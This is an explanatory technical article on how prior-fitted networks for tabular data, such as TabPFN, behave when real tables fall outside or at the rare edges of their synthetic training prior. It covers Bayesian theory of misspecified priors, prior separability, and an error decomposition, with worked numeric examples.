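# Prior-fitted networks on data outside their training prior

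## What is a prior-fitted network, and when is data outside its prior?

A prior-fitted network (PFN) is a neural network that makes predictions for tables of data after training only on artificial tables. A program generates those tables by sampling from the prior, a distribution that the developers designed. To predict which borrowers will default, a bank analyst gives the network the whole table of past borrowers with their outcomes, adds the new borrowers, and gets back a probability of default for each new one. The network's weights stay fixed after training, so it uses the bank's table as input rather than being fitted to it in the usual sense.

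*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method under the name "prior-data fitted network". Its best-known descendants are the TabPFN models, now a product of Prior Labs, which have become hard to outperform. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 classification methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. TabPFN-3 and a rival model, TabICLv2, performed best on average, without any tuning.

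That result is a little odd, because the theory behind PFNs concerns Bayesian prediction and holds only for data that the prior could have produced. Real datasets, such as a bank's loan records, don't come from the generator that produced the training data.

### How training and prediction work

A toy prior from Müller, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, is handy for following the procedure. It describes straight lines. With a single feature, the generator draws a slope $w$ from a standard normal distribution, draws each input $x$ from a standard normal as well, and sets the label to $y = wx$ plus noise with variance 0.1. Each slope defines a task, meaning one data-generating process, or more exactly one joint distribution of features and labels. Training then repeats the following cycle a very large number of times:

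1. Draw a task from the prior: a slope of 0.7, say.
2. Draw a dataset from the task: thirty points scattered around that line.
3. Hide the labels of some rows. The rows that keep their labels are the context, and the rows without labels are the queries.
4. Feed context and queries to the network, which outputs a probability distribution over possible labels for each query.
5. Score each distribution by its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the hidden label, and adjust the weights slightly to lower the score.

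The average of this score is the cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers. The next cycle starts from a new task, so the training data never runs out.

The network is a transformer, the architecture behind language models. In the 2021 design, the context rows exchange information with one another, while each query draws only on the context. Nothing in the input marks a row's position, so shuffling the rows doesn't change the predictions. During training, the split between context and queries varies at random from dataset to dataset, so one set of weights can handle many context sizes, up to a maximum. For numerical labels, the network outputs a probability for each of a fixed set of intervals. Müller and colleagues chose the intervals so that each holds the same share of labels under the prior, which means the output scale also comes from the prior.

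To use a trained PFN, an analyst replaces the artificial dataset with a real one and runs the same computation without the scoring or weight update. Some variants retrieve the context rows most similar to each query and condition only on those. Training takes a lot of computation but happens only once, and a prediction then takes seconds. Training TabPFN v2, the version published in *Nature* in 2025, took about 2,700 GPU-hours.

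### The distribution that training aims at

Bayesian inference gives an exact answer to the problem the network faces in step 4. Write $D$ for the context, $x$ for the query and $t$ for the unknown task. The posterior predictive distribution (PPD) is

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, t)\, p(t \mid D)\, dt .$$

The integral averages the labels that all tasks allowed by the prior would give to the query, weighting each task by its probability given the context. With the straight-line prior, the integral has a simple solution. If the context is a single row with $x = 1$ and $y = 2$, the slope's posterior mean is 1.82, a bit below 2 because the prior gives more weight to slopes near zero. At $x = 2$, the PPD is a normal distribution with mean 3.64 and standard deviation 0.68.

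The training cycle never computes this integral, yet the PPD is what minimises its loss. To see why, fix one context and one query, and imagine collecting all the training datasets in which exactly these appear. Their hidden labels differ, because different tasks can produce the same context and because labels are noisy, and the frequencies of those labels are, by definition, the PPD. If the network outputs a distribution $q$, its average log loss over the collection equals the entropy of the PPD, which the network cannot influence, plus the KL divergence between the PPD and $q$. KL divergence is the expected extra log loss from predicting with one distribution when another is true; it is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. Averaging over everything the prior generates gives the whole training loss:

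$$\ell(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x, D \,\sim\, \text{prior}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, D)\,\|\,q_\theta(\cdot \mid x, D)\big)\big] + \text{constant}.$$

A network flexible enough to reach the minimum must output the PPD.

The result is limited because that expectation averages over contexts and queries in proportion to how often the prior generates them. A kind of context that appears once in a billion datasets has almost no effect on the loss. If the prior never generates a kind of context, it has no effect on the loss, so training doesn't constrain the network's output there.

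On data that the prior can generate, trained networks come close to the exact PPD. Müller and colleagues tested this on Gaussian processes, a class of priors over functions for which the exact PPD has a formula, and found means and confidence intervals nearly indistinguishable from the exact ones. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*. They took features from the realistic generator of a current model, produced labels with small random neural networks, and compared a PFN with a long run of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that approaches the exact answer given enough computing time. The sampler performed slightly better. The gap depended mostly on which datasets were probable in training. It appeared at small contexts when training sizes were spread evenly, and at large contexts when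 training sizes favoured small tables.

A PFN can predict badly even on data from its prior. In their position paper, Müller and colleagues trained a PFN on coin flips, where each task had its own probability of heads, and then gave it contexts containing only heads. Exact Bayesian inference would become more confident of heads with every flip. The original PFN architecture failed to do this because a transformer without position information has difficulty counting identical rows. The prior generates such contexts, so not every bad prediction is due to the prior.

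### What a tabular prior generates

Straight lines would model hospital records poorly, so TabPFN and its competitors use a structural causal model (SCM), a random graph of variables in which each variable is a function of its parents plus noise. In Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), the generator first picks the number of rows and features. It then samples a graph whose arrows never form a loop, fills the variables that have no parents with random values, and follows the arrows to compute the rest, combining each variable's parents through a randomly chosen function. Finally, it selects some variables as features and another as the label, and post-processes the table. If A influences B and C, and both influence D, the table might include A and C as features and D as the label, but leave out B. B then causes variation in D that the features cannot explain.

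Developers keep adding to this recipe. For TabPFN-3, Prior Labs added richer categorical variables, spatial relationships, rows ordered in time, and tasks in which the queries come from a different distribution than the context. One change shows how a gap in the prior can surface in use. TabPFN-2.5 handled wave-like data well in general but struggled when the waves were rapid. Prior Labs improved the wave functions in the generator, and reports that TabPFN-3 does well across the full range of frequencies. (The architecture changed between the two versions as well, so the generator may not deserve all the credit.)

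Because the recipe is so rich, nobody can write down the probability it gives to a particular table. One can only run the generator and look at what comes out. Müller and colleagues list this among the method's current shortcomings. They say the set of datasets a PFN covers is less well defined than for other Bayesian methods, so it is less clear what data a PFN works well on. Zhang, Maddix Robinson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitra* that research on these models now focuses more on priors than on architectures, and that it lacks good guiding principles.

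### The main models and their stated limits

Prior Labs released TabPFN-3.5 in September 2026, and it was still the newest model in the company's *Changelog* (2026) in late November. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) lists the sizes for the whole family, and the company's documentation adds a limit of 20,000 columns. The row limit for TabPFN-2.5 changed after release. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) gives 50,000 rows, while Prior Labs' *Introducing Scaling Mode for TabPFN* (2025) reports leading results up to 100,000.

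Outside the family, *TabICLv2* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) presents the successor to TabICL. Mitra comes from the team behind the machine-learning toolkit AutoGluon, whose *Foundational Models* gives the dataset sizes at which Mitra excels. *Mitra-v2 Technical Report* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version still trained on synthetic data, but drawn from a much larger and more varied distribution. Unlike the others, TabDPT learns from real tables, as Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) note in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*. By a strict definition it is therefore not a PFN, because nobody designed the distribution its training tables come from. The table gives only the training data for TabICL, Mitra-v2 and TabDPT.

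| Model | Released | Training data | Rows | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v1 | 2023 | synthetic | 1,000 | 100 |
| TabPFN v2 | January 2025 | synthetic | 10,000 | 500 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | November 2025 | synthetic; default classifier then fine-tuned on real data | 50,000, later 100,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3 | May 2026 | synthetic | 1,000,000, or 100,000, or 1,000 | 200, or 2,000, or 20,000 respectively |
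| TabPFN-3.5 | September 2026 | synthetic | 1,000,000 | 6,000 recommended, 20,000 at most |
| TabICL | 2025 | synthetic | – | – |
| TabICLv2 | February 2026 | synthetic | run on 1,000,000 | run with 500 |
| Mitra | 2025 | synthetic | best below 5,000 | best below 100 |
| Mitra-v2 | September 2026 | synthetic | – | – |
| TabDPT | 2025 | real tables | – | – |

The default TabPFN-2.5 classifier has been fine-tuned, so an analyst who loads it is not using a network trained purely on the designed prior. This is easy to miss because the Prior Labs model card mentions it in a comment in the sample code.

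These limits are developers' advice and do not mark where the prior ends. Prior Labs says the TabPFN-3 figures cover the range in which its benchmarks showed leading performance, and that other sizes may also work. TabICLv2 has a partly redesigned attention mechanism, intended to help it generalise to larger datasets without the computation needed to train on very long inputs. A table can therefore fall within a model's advertised range and still be larger than any the model was trained on.

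### Rare, off-support and shifted data

"The data doesn't fit the prior" can mean several different things, and the straight-line prior is simple enough to keep them apart.

The first example is a real dataset whose true slope is 0.7. About two thirds of training tasks have a slope between −1 and 1, so training covered this kind of data thoroughly. The theory applies, and a good network should come close to the PPD.

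A slope of 4 is rare but still within the prior. About one training dataset in sixteen thousand has a line at least that steep, counting both directions. Exact Bayesian inference would find the right slope given enough rows. The network is less likely to find it, because such datasets made up a tiny part of its training loss. Hülskamp and colleagues found that some error remains after training, especially in settings that are rare under the prior, even in larger models.

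If the prior contains only straight lines and the labels follow a sine wave, no line in the prior matches the task. The task is outside the prior's support, which is the set of tasks the prior can produce or approximate arbitrarily closely, and its data is off-support. (The definition includes approximation because a slope of exactly 0.7 has probability zero under a continuous distribution, while any range of slopes around it has positive probability.) Adding rows does not remove the mismatch, even with exact inference, because every prediction is still based on straight lines. The mismatch may not be visible in the table, since five noisy points from a sine wave can look very much like five noisy points from a line.

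The border between rare and impossible data is sharp under a toy prior but blurry under an SCM prior. A generator that only makes smooth curves can still approximate a sudden jump with a very steep curve, so the jump is technically in the prior's support, though perhaps no training dataset contained anything like it. The distinction matters a great deal for exact inference, because enough data can overcome a small prior probability but not a zero one. It probably matters much less for a trained network, which has seen almost no relevant examples in either case.

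The query rows can also follow a different distribution from the context rows, which is called distribution shift. Suppose the slope is an ordinary 0.7 and the context inputs lie around zero, but the query is at $x = 10$. Exact inference still works well by extending the line, but queries that far out almost never appeared in training. The proportions of different groups of rows can also shift. Kim and colleagues simulated four groups, two of which together made up 90% of the context, while all four were equally common among the queries. TabPFN-3's mean accuracy across the groups was about 66%, but its accuracy on the worst group was only about 31%.

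Shifted data can still fall within the prior's support. A generator that always draws context and query rows in the same way cannot produce a shift, but a developer can build shifts into the generator, as Prior Labs did for TabPFN-3. For TabPFN-3.5, Prior Labs went further and generated tables whose test rows belong to a different group than the training rows. Whether a new hospital is unfamiliar to the model then depends on whether its difference from the old hospitals resembles the differences between groups in the generated tables.

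A table can also be outside the prior's support because of its size. Hülskamp and colleagues treat the prior as a distribution over pairs of a task and a number of context rows, and use this to formally divide real data into a part the prior can express and a part it cannot. If no training table had more than 1,000 rows, a table with 50,000 is off-support even if its task is ordinary. The formula for the PPD works for any number of rows, so the prior over tasks may still be good, and any problem lies in the network.

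Whether data lies within the prior's support does not determine whether a PFN will fail, since the coin-flip network failed inside its prior and Müller and colleagues note that PFNs sometimes generalise beyond theirs. The failures could also differ in kind. A network might lose accuracy while its probabilities stay calibrated, which a careful user can tolerate, or it might be confidently wrong. It might also perform reasonably well but worse than a conventional model tuned on the same table, as TabPFN-3.5 still does on some large, grouped and time-ordered data.

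## What would exact Bayesian inference do with the wrong prior?

A PFN can predict badly because its prior is bad or because the network approximates the PPD poorly. Computing the PPD exactly for every table would remove the second problem, but the prior could still be misspecified, meaning that it doesn't match the real distribution of tasks. If the prior gives the true task far too little probability, the resulting error becomes small given enough rows. If it leaves the task out altogether, the error can persist however many rows there are.

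### The price of a bad weighting

Suppose the prior is a list of tasks with weights, and the task that generated the data is on the list with weight $w$. Predict the labels one at a time, adding each row to the context once its label is known, and for now treat the features as given. Multiplying together the probabilities that the PPD gave to the labels yields the probability that the whole prior gives to the sequence. That probability is a weighted sum over tasks, so it is at least as large as the true task's own share:

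$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n) = \sum_t w_t\, p_t(y_1,\dots,y_n) \;\ge\; w\, p_{\text{true}}(y_1,\dots,y_n).$$

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides shows that the PPD's total log loss is at most $\ln(1/w)$ higher than that of a forecaster who knew the true task from the start. For a weight of one in a million, the difference is at most 13.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). This bound doesn't depend on the number of rows.

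Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* gives this bound for sequences in general and shows that it also limits the errors in the predicted probabilities. With two classes and a weight of one in a million, the expected number of predictions that are off by more than ten percentage points is below 700, however many rows the table has.

Under the straight-line prior, each individual slope has probability zero, so the bound needs adjusting. The total loss now grows with the logarithm of the number of rows, because estimating the slope to more decimal places takes more information. The part of the loss caused by a poorly matched prior still doesn't grow as rows are added. If the true slope is 4 instead of 0.7, exact inference loses at most another 7.8 nats in total, or less than 0.008 nats per row over 1,000 rows.

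A similar result holds on average over many datasets. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*, consider a learner whose prior differs from the distribution that real tasks come from. If the two distributions rule out exactly the same sets of tasks, the mismatch adds at most the KL divergence between them to the average total loss on a dataset. The added loss per row therefore goes to zero as the number of rows grows.

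### When the true task is missing

If $w$ is zero, $\ln(1/w)$ is infinite and the bound is useless. Exact inference still settles somewhere, and a comparison of two tasks in the prior, A and B, shows where. Each new row multiplies the odds of A against B by the ratio of the probabilities that the two tasks give to the row. Averaged over many rows, the logarithm of this ratio approaches

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{truth}\,\|\,B) - \mathrm{KL}(\text{truth}\,\|\,A).$$

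If A is closer to the truth by this measure, the odds in its favour grow exponentially and eventually outweigh any prior preference for B, even if A is false.

*Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Nagler, 2023) shows that, under certain conditions, the PPD that a PFN imitates converges with probability one to the label probabilities of $p^*$, the task in the prior's support with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) had already established the main step, that the posterior gathers around the points of the support closest to the truth in KL divergence. Nagler's proof builds on a version of this result from *Bayesian asymptotics with misspecified models* (De Blasi and Walker, 2012).

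The theorem is for classification, and its conditions are easy to skip over:

- The rows are independent draws from one unchanging task. Tables ordered in time often violate this.
- There is exactly one closest task, and its divergence from the truth is finite. A task that gives probability zero to something that really happens is infinitely far away, so at least one task in the support must avoid this.
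- The prior doesn't spread its probability too thinly over too many dissimilar tasks. Formally, one covers the support with small patches of similar tasks, raises each patch's prior probability to a power $\alpha$, and checks that the sum is finite. This must work for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1/2, with the patches shrinking as $\alpha$ does.

Raising tiny probabilities to a small power makes them count for much more (one in a million to the power 0.1 is about 0.25), so a long tail of improbable, mutually different tasks can break the last condition. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) shows with examples that positive prior probability near the closest task isn't enough by itself.

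Exact inference may also fail to settle on an answer when no single hypothesis in the prior is closest to the truth. For example, if a coin is fair but the prior allows only heads probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, both are equally far from the truth, and the odds between them depend only on how many more heads than tails have come up. That difference follows a random walk and typically reaches about 100 in either direction after 10,000 flips, which makes the odds enormous. Exact inference would become almost certain of 0.7, later almost certain of 0.3, and would keep switching forever.

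Sometimes the support contains no closest task, because for every task in it, another is closer to the truth. De Blasi and Walker show that the posterior then concentrates on tasks whose divergence from the truth is nearly minimal. They also note that one generally can't know whether a closest task exists, since the truth is unknown.

Nagler regards the SCM priors used for real PFNs as rich enough to be practically unrestricted, but leaves open how quickly their posteriors narrow. The theorem is therefore better read as a description of what to expect than as a guarantee for any particular model. It also applies only to the PPD, not to the network. Nagler analyses the network's behaviour on large contexts separately, in terms of bias and variance.

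### A fair coin under a prior without fair coins

The coin becomes more informative when one of the allowed values is closer than the other. Let the prior allow heads probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6, with equal weight, and let the true probability be 0.5. The divergences from the truth are

$$\mathrm{KL}(0.5\,\|\,0.6) = 0.020, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(0.5\,\|\,0.3) = 0.087 .$$

After 100 flips with 50 heads, the odds in favour of 0.6 are $(0.6 \times 0.4)^{50} / (0.3 \times 0.7)^{50}$, or about 790 to 1. The PPD for heads is then 0.5996. More flips move it closer to 0.6, and it never reaches 0.5, even though the context contains 50 heads in 100 flips. From then on, the average log loss is about 0.020 nats per flip higher than it would be if the prediction were 0.5, and more data does not reduce this excess.

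If the prior also includes the true value with a weight of one in a million, and the rest is split evenly as before, almost nothing changes for the first several hundred flips. The evidence for 0.5 over 0.6 accumulates at 0.020 nats per flip and has to make up an initial deficit of 13.1 nats, which takes about 640 flips. After that, the PPD moves to 0.5 and the extra loss stops. A tiny weight and a zero weight therefore lead to very different results in the long run, but they may be impossible to tell apart on a table of 300 rows.

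### Certainty about a wrong task

In the coin example, the posterior ends up practically certain of something false, but the predictions need not be overconfident. A PFN's user never sees the posterior, which is a distribution over tasks, and sees only the PPD, which is a distribution over labels. If the true heads probability were 0.9, the same prior would again lead to near-certainty about 0.6, and the PPD would be too cautious, giving 60% to an outcome that occurs 90% of the time.

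In *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) prove that Bayesian credible sets for a task's parameters are not valid confidence sets when the model is wrong. For example, an interval that holds 95% of the posterior for a slope may not contain the best-fitting slope in 95% of repeated samples.

How well the labels themselves are predicted depends a lot on whether the prior allows for noise that the features can't explain. Jeon and Van Roy analyze a linear regression in which the prior wrongly sets one feature's coefficient to zero. With $d$ features and noise variance $\sigma^2$, their bound leaves an error of $1/(2d\sigma^2)$ nats per row that no amount of data removes. For ten features and a noise variance of 0.01, that is 5 nats per row, which is large. The predictions have a standard deviation of about 0.1, but the ignored feature raises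 the typical error to about 0.33. If the ignored coefficient has its typical size, intervals meant to contain 95% of the labels would contain about 45%.

The error drops sharply if the prior also overstates the noise by exactly the amount of variation that the ignored feature causes. The leftover error becomes $\tfrac12\ln(1+1/(d\sigma^2))$, or 1.2 nats per row in the same example. The predictions are still less precise than they could be, but their stated spread matches their actual errors. SCM generators do something similar, because they leave some variables out of the table and so produce many tasks with unexplained variation. That should help exact inference widen its predictions when it can't find the right rule. But to widen them only where the rule fails, it needs a prior that contains tasks with noise that varies in that way.

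### When the prior ties features to labels

So far we have treated the features as given, but a PFN's prior generates them too. Each task consists of a feature distribution, which generates the rows' features, and a labelling rule, which gives the label probabilities for each row. Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, call a prior separable if it draws the two independently. Under a non-separable prior, knowing the feature distribution changes the probabilities of the labelling rules.

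The definition of the PPD depends on whether the prior is separable. The formula in the previous section weights tasks by their probability given the context, which is correct for a separable prior. Under a non-separable prior, the query's features are also evidence about the task, so the weights must depend on the query too. The network is trained to approximate this query-dependent version, since it receives the query's features when it predicts the label. Nagler mentioned the possibility in a remark and called it unintuitive.

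An example in the paper's appendix shows the effect with two equally likely tasks and one feature, which is either 0 or 1. In the first task, the feature is 0 in 80% of rows and every label is 1. In the second, the feature is 0 in 20% of rows and every label is 0. Although the label doesn't depend on the feature within either task, the correct probability of label 1 for a query with feature 0 and an empty context is 0.8 rather than 0.5, because a 0 is four times as likely in the first task.

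This influence of the query fades as the context grows, provided the posterior settles on one task. If the prior contains the truth, nothing is left to worry about. Under misspecification there remains the matter of which task the posterior settles on, and here the coupling can do lasting damage. Write $p_0$ for the true distribution and $p$ for a task in the prior. The divergence between them splits into two parts:

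$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0\|p) = \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(x)\,\|\,p(x)\big)}_{\text{features}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_0}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid x)\big)}_{\text{labels}} .$$

Someone predicting loan defaults cares only about the label part, but exact inference minimises the sum of the feature and label parts. This makes no difference if the prior is separable, because its support then pairs every feature distribution with every labelling rule. So the closest task combines the best available feature distribution with the best available rule.

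With a non-separable prior the best rule may come only with the wrong features. Kobialka and colleagues prove this with two tasks (it is their Proposition 3). Suppose that in reality the feature and the label are independent standard normal variables, and that the prior contains only these tasks:

| Task | Feature centred at | Label centred at | Feature part | Label part | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
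| A | 2.45 | 0 | 3 nats | 0 nats | 3 nats |
| B | 0 | 2 | 0 nats | 2 nats | 2 nats |

Task A has the right labelling rule, but Task B has a smaller sum, so with enough rows Task B gets almost all of the posterior probability. Exact inference then predicts labels around 2 when they lie around 0. Its predictions stay 2 nats per row worse than the correct rule's, however many rows are added, even though the prior contained that rule. Moving both centres further out while keeping the sums one nat apart makes the label predictions worse without limit.

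In an SCM prior, a single random graph produces both features and labels, so the distribution of the features carries information about the labels. For example, let A be standard normal, let B be 2A plus standard normal noise, and let the generator pick one of them at random as the label. If B is the label, the feature has variance 1 and the label's remaining variance given the feature is also 1. If A is the label, the feature has variance 5 and the remaining variance is only 0.2. The product of the two variances is 1 in both cases, so a higher-variance feature indicates a more predictable label. Kobialka and colleagues prove a general form of this relationship for linear SCMs with normal noise of fixed variance.

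Mixing several generators has the same effect. If one kind of generator produces both distinctive features and distinctive rules, then seeing features typical of that generator makes its rules more probable. The paper shows that a mixture of two separable priors stays separable only if both use the same prior over feature distributions or the same prior over labelling rules. The original TabPFN drew half its datasets from SCMs and half from neural networks with random weights. TabICL uses 70% neural and 30% tree-based SCMs, and Mitra also combines SCMs with tree-based generators. By this result, none of these priors should be separable.

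Whether that hurts in practice is unknown, as the paper acknowledges. Finding out would require retraining a full-sized model on a separable version of its prior. The coupling could also be useful if real data tie features to labels in a similar way. Kobialka and colleagues trained a variant of TabICL that accepts extra rows without labels, which under a separable prior would not help exact inference learn the labelling rule. On real classification datasets with 16 to 96 labelled rows, the extra rows raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points over a matched model without them. This modest gain suggests that the coupling in the prior resembles something in real tables. Two proposed ways to avoid the risk are drawing one SCM for the features and an independent one for the labels, and training on a range of coupling strengths.

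The choice of PPD also affects measurements of how well a network imitates exact inference. In a toy prior where Kobialka and colleagues could calculate everything exactly, using the PPD that ignores the query as the reference overstated the network's error by a factor of about 95. Using this PPD can also make exact inference itself appear to fail tests of whether a model's predictions are coherent.

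### How much the prior weighs in a small table

Results about endless rows are little comfort to an analyst with 300. Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2019), in *Generalized Variational Inference*, use an older result that is helpful here. It describes the posterior as the distribution $q$ over tasks that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim q}\big[\text{total log loss of task } t \text{ on the context}\big] + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\text{prior}).$$

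The first term gains a contribution with every row, while the second is a single charge for moving away from the prior. In a large table the charge hardly matters. In a small one it can decide the outcome, and then the weights deserve as much attention as the support. Spread over 100 rows, the 13.8 nats for a weight of one in a million come to as much as 0.14 nats per row, several times the permanent cost of the missing fair coin. (The charge is infinite for any distribution that puts probability outside the support, which is why no number of rows can bring back a missing task.)

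A slightly wrong prior can still be better than a vague one when data are scarce. *A Bayesian Prevalence Incidence Cure model for estimating survival* (2026) includes a simulation where the informative prior came from a different age group than the data. With 40 patients, this prior gave less biased estimates than a vague prior for every parameter. With 400 patients, the prior still strongly influenced the estimates because it was narrow as well as slightly wrong, and the authors suggest that a vague prior might be preferable at larger sample sizes.

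The most direct evidence on PFNs and small tables comes from *When Data Is Scarce*, in which van Leeuwen and van Erp studied prediction with fewer than 500 rows. In simulations, they gave conventional statistical models the correct form and tested how informative their parameter priors had to be to match a PFN. The PFNs were competitive even with models whose priors were strong and well calibrated. On small samples drawn from TabArena, a benchmark of real tables, PFNs beat both traditional regression and tree-based methods.

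With so few rows, a badly weighted prior should lead to poor predictions, so these results suggest that current priors put reasonable weight on the kinds of task tested. But the results can't separate the effect of the prior from that of the network, and simulated data from standard statistical models is probably close to what PFN generators produce. For a laboratory whose measurements look nothing like the TabArena tables, the prior could make predictions worse, with only a few hundred rows to correct it.

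## What does the trained network do where its prior gives no guidance?

Exact inference under an incomplete prior is at least predictable, because with enough rows it settles on the closest task in the prior. A trained network may not do the same, because its training loss doesn't constrain its predictions on datasets the generator never produces. Two networks could therefore match the PPD equally well on everything the prior generates and still give very different predictions for an off-support table.

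How much freedom this leaves depends on the table. If the prior contains only straight lines and the labels follow a sine wave, five noisy points still resemble many training contexts, and the network should predict roughly what exact inference would. With 500 points, the wave is clear. The PPD formula still gives an answer, since normal noise could in principle scatter the points of a line into any shape, but no realistic training run would include such a dataset. If a table is impossible under every task in the prior, the formula divides zero by zero, and the network has no PPD to approximate. The network's output then depends on its architecture and on how well the computations it learned on other tables carry over.

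### Five parts of the error

Hülskamp and colleagues compare a network in real use with an oracle that knows the true task behind every dataset, so that only label noise remains. Their Proposition 2 splits the network's extra log loss over this oracle into five terms:

$$\text{excess loss} = P + \lambda\,(A + C + T) + (1-\lambda)\,O .$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of real use that the prior can express, counted over pairs of a task and a number of context rows. The terms are:

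- **Coverage error** $P$. For each real task, find the task in the prior's support whose label probabilities are closest to the true ones, and take the KL divergence between the two. $P$ is the average over real tasks. Only the labels count, so a task with unfamiliar features but a familiar labelling rule adds nothing.
- **Amortization error** $A$. This is the average KL divergence between the PPD and the network's output on data from the prior. (Inference is "amortized" when developers pay most of its computing cost once, during training.)
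- **Context error** $C$. Even exact inference does worse than the oracle, because a finite context leaves some doubt about the task. $C$ is this loss, averaged over the prior.
- **Transport error** $T$. Real use may favour tasks or table sizes on which the network does unusually badly or well. $T$ is the covariance, under the prior, between the network's excess loss on a task and the factor by which real use over-represents that task.
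- **Off-support error** $O$. On real data that the prior cannot express, $O$ is the network's average log loss minus that of the closest task in the prior.

$P$, $A$ and $C$ are never negative, but $T$ and $O$ can be. An example with three tasks shows how the terms fit together, with losses in nats:

| Task | Weight in the prior | Share of real use | Network's excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
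| Rare | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.10 |
| Missing | 0 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

The prior can express the common and rare tasks, so $\lambda$ is 0.8. On data from the prior, the network's average excess loss is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.028, which is $A + C$. Suppose 0.020 of this is context error and 0.008 is amortization error. In real use, the rare task makes up 37.5% of the expressible data instead of 10%, which raises the average to 0.625 × 0.02 + 0.375 × 0.10 = 0.050. The transport error is the increase, 0.050 − 0.028 = 0.022.

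For the missing task, suppose the closest task in the prior is 0.30 nats from the truth. The coverage error is then 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06. The network's own excess loss was only 0.25, so the off-support error is −0.05. Altogether,

$$0.06 + 0.8\,(0.008 + 0.020 + 0.022) + 0.2\,(-0.05) = 0.09,$$

which equals the average of the table's last column, weighted by real use.

Of the five terms, pretraining directly targets only the amortization error, which contributes 0.0064 of the 0.09 here, so a much longer training run on the same prior would barely help this user. Wrong weights aren't harmful in themselves. The transport error would be zero if the network did equally well on the common and rare tasks, however wrong the prior's frequencies for them were. It would be negative if the common task were even more frequent in real use than in the prior.

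If an analyst only ever meets a slope of 0.7, $\lambda$ is 0, because the straight-line prior gives every exact slope probability zero. The coverage error is then also zero, and all of the excess loss is counted in the off-support term, even though the network should handle this task well. The split is more useful for a varied stream of datasets, such as all the tables that users upload in a year, than for a single task.

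### How a network can beat the closest task

A negative off-support error means that the network predicts better than the best single task in its prior. Even exact inference can do this, because the PPD averages over tasks. For example, a coin might be fair while the prior allows only 0.3 and 0.7 as the probability of heads, with equal weight. Before the first flip, the PPD gives heads a probability of 0.5, which is correct even though neither allowed value is. The advantage fades as flips accumulate and one value dominates the posterior.

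With a large context, averaging over tasks no longer helps much. A network can then predict better than the closest task in the prior only by departing from exact inference, for example because it has learned a general method that also works on tasks the generator never produced. The network can't gain this advantage when a table is off-support only because of its size, since the closest task is then the true one and no other predictions can be better on average than the true task's.

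The off-support error can also be positive for a network that reproduces the PPD exactly. Hülskamp and colleagues choose the closest task by its label probabilities alone. If the prior ties features to labels, the exact posterior may instead concentrate on a task that fits the features better but the labels worse.

### Small errors in rare places

On data from the prior, the network came very close to the Markov chain Monte Carlo reference, for which Hülskamp and colleagues ran 24 separate sampling chains per task, with contexts of up to 4,096 rows. The remaining gap came mostly from particular rows near the boundary between the classes, and much less from particular tasks. The worst 10% of inputs accounted for 60–66% of the total divergence at 64 context rows and over 80% at 1,024 rows or more, while the worst 10% of tasks accounted for at most a third.

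The sampler's errors are also largest near the boundary, but they don't explain the whole gap. At 64 rows, the network was 1.7 times as far from the pooled reference as a single chain was. At 4,096 rows, it was 5.5 times as far, or 11 times if training had favoured small tables. Yet the network's probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated on average from 64 rows upwards, so a network can be well calibrated on average without matching the PPD.

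In regression, the gap at medium context sizes came almost entirely from tasks with little noise. Exact inference narrows down such a task quickly as rows are added. The network did so more slowly. Its median prediction was further from the true function, and it compensated with wider predictive distributions.

In a further test, the researchers moved the data into regions where training examples are scarce by multiplying all features by 1.5, 2 or 3. They still drew the labels from the prior's labelling rules, so the PPD remained the right target. From 64 rows upwards, the gap between the network and the sampler grew as the scaling factor increased. At 4,096 rows, the network's loss relative to the sampler exceeded the sampler's loss relative to the oracle. Networks trained on different mixes of table sizes, which had behaved much alike on ordinary inputs, also differed more on the scaled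 inputs. This is what one would expect if the training loss only weakly constrains the output in these regions.

### Networks that disagree with each other

Nobody can compute a reference PPD for a full SCM prior. However, one can train several networks with the same settings but different random seeds and separate training data, then compare their predictions. If the networks disagree on an input, training did not determine the prediction there.

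Disagreement between networks also gives some information about the size of the error. Suppose two networks give the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Their average log loss is 0.399 nats, but a prediction that averages their probabilities gives the label 0.7 and has a loss of 0.357. The loss of the averaged prediction is never higher than the networks' average loss, and the two are equal only if the networks agree. On data from the prior, this reduction in loss is a part of the amortization error that one can measure without knowing the PPD, but it does not reveal any error that all the networks share.

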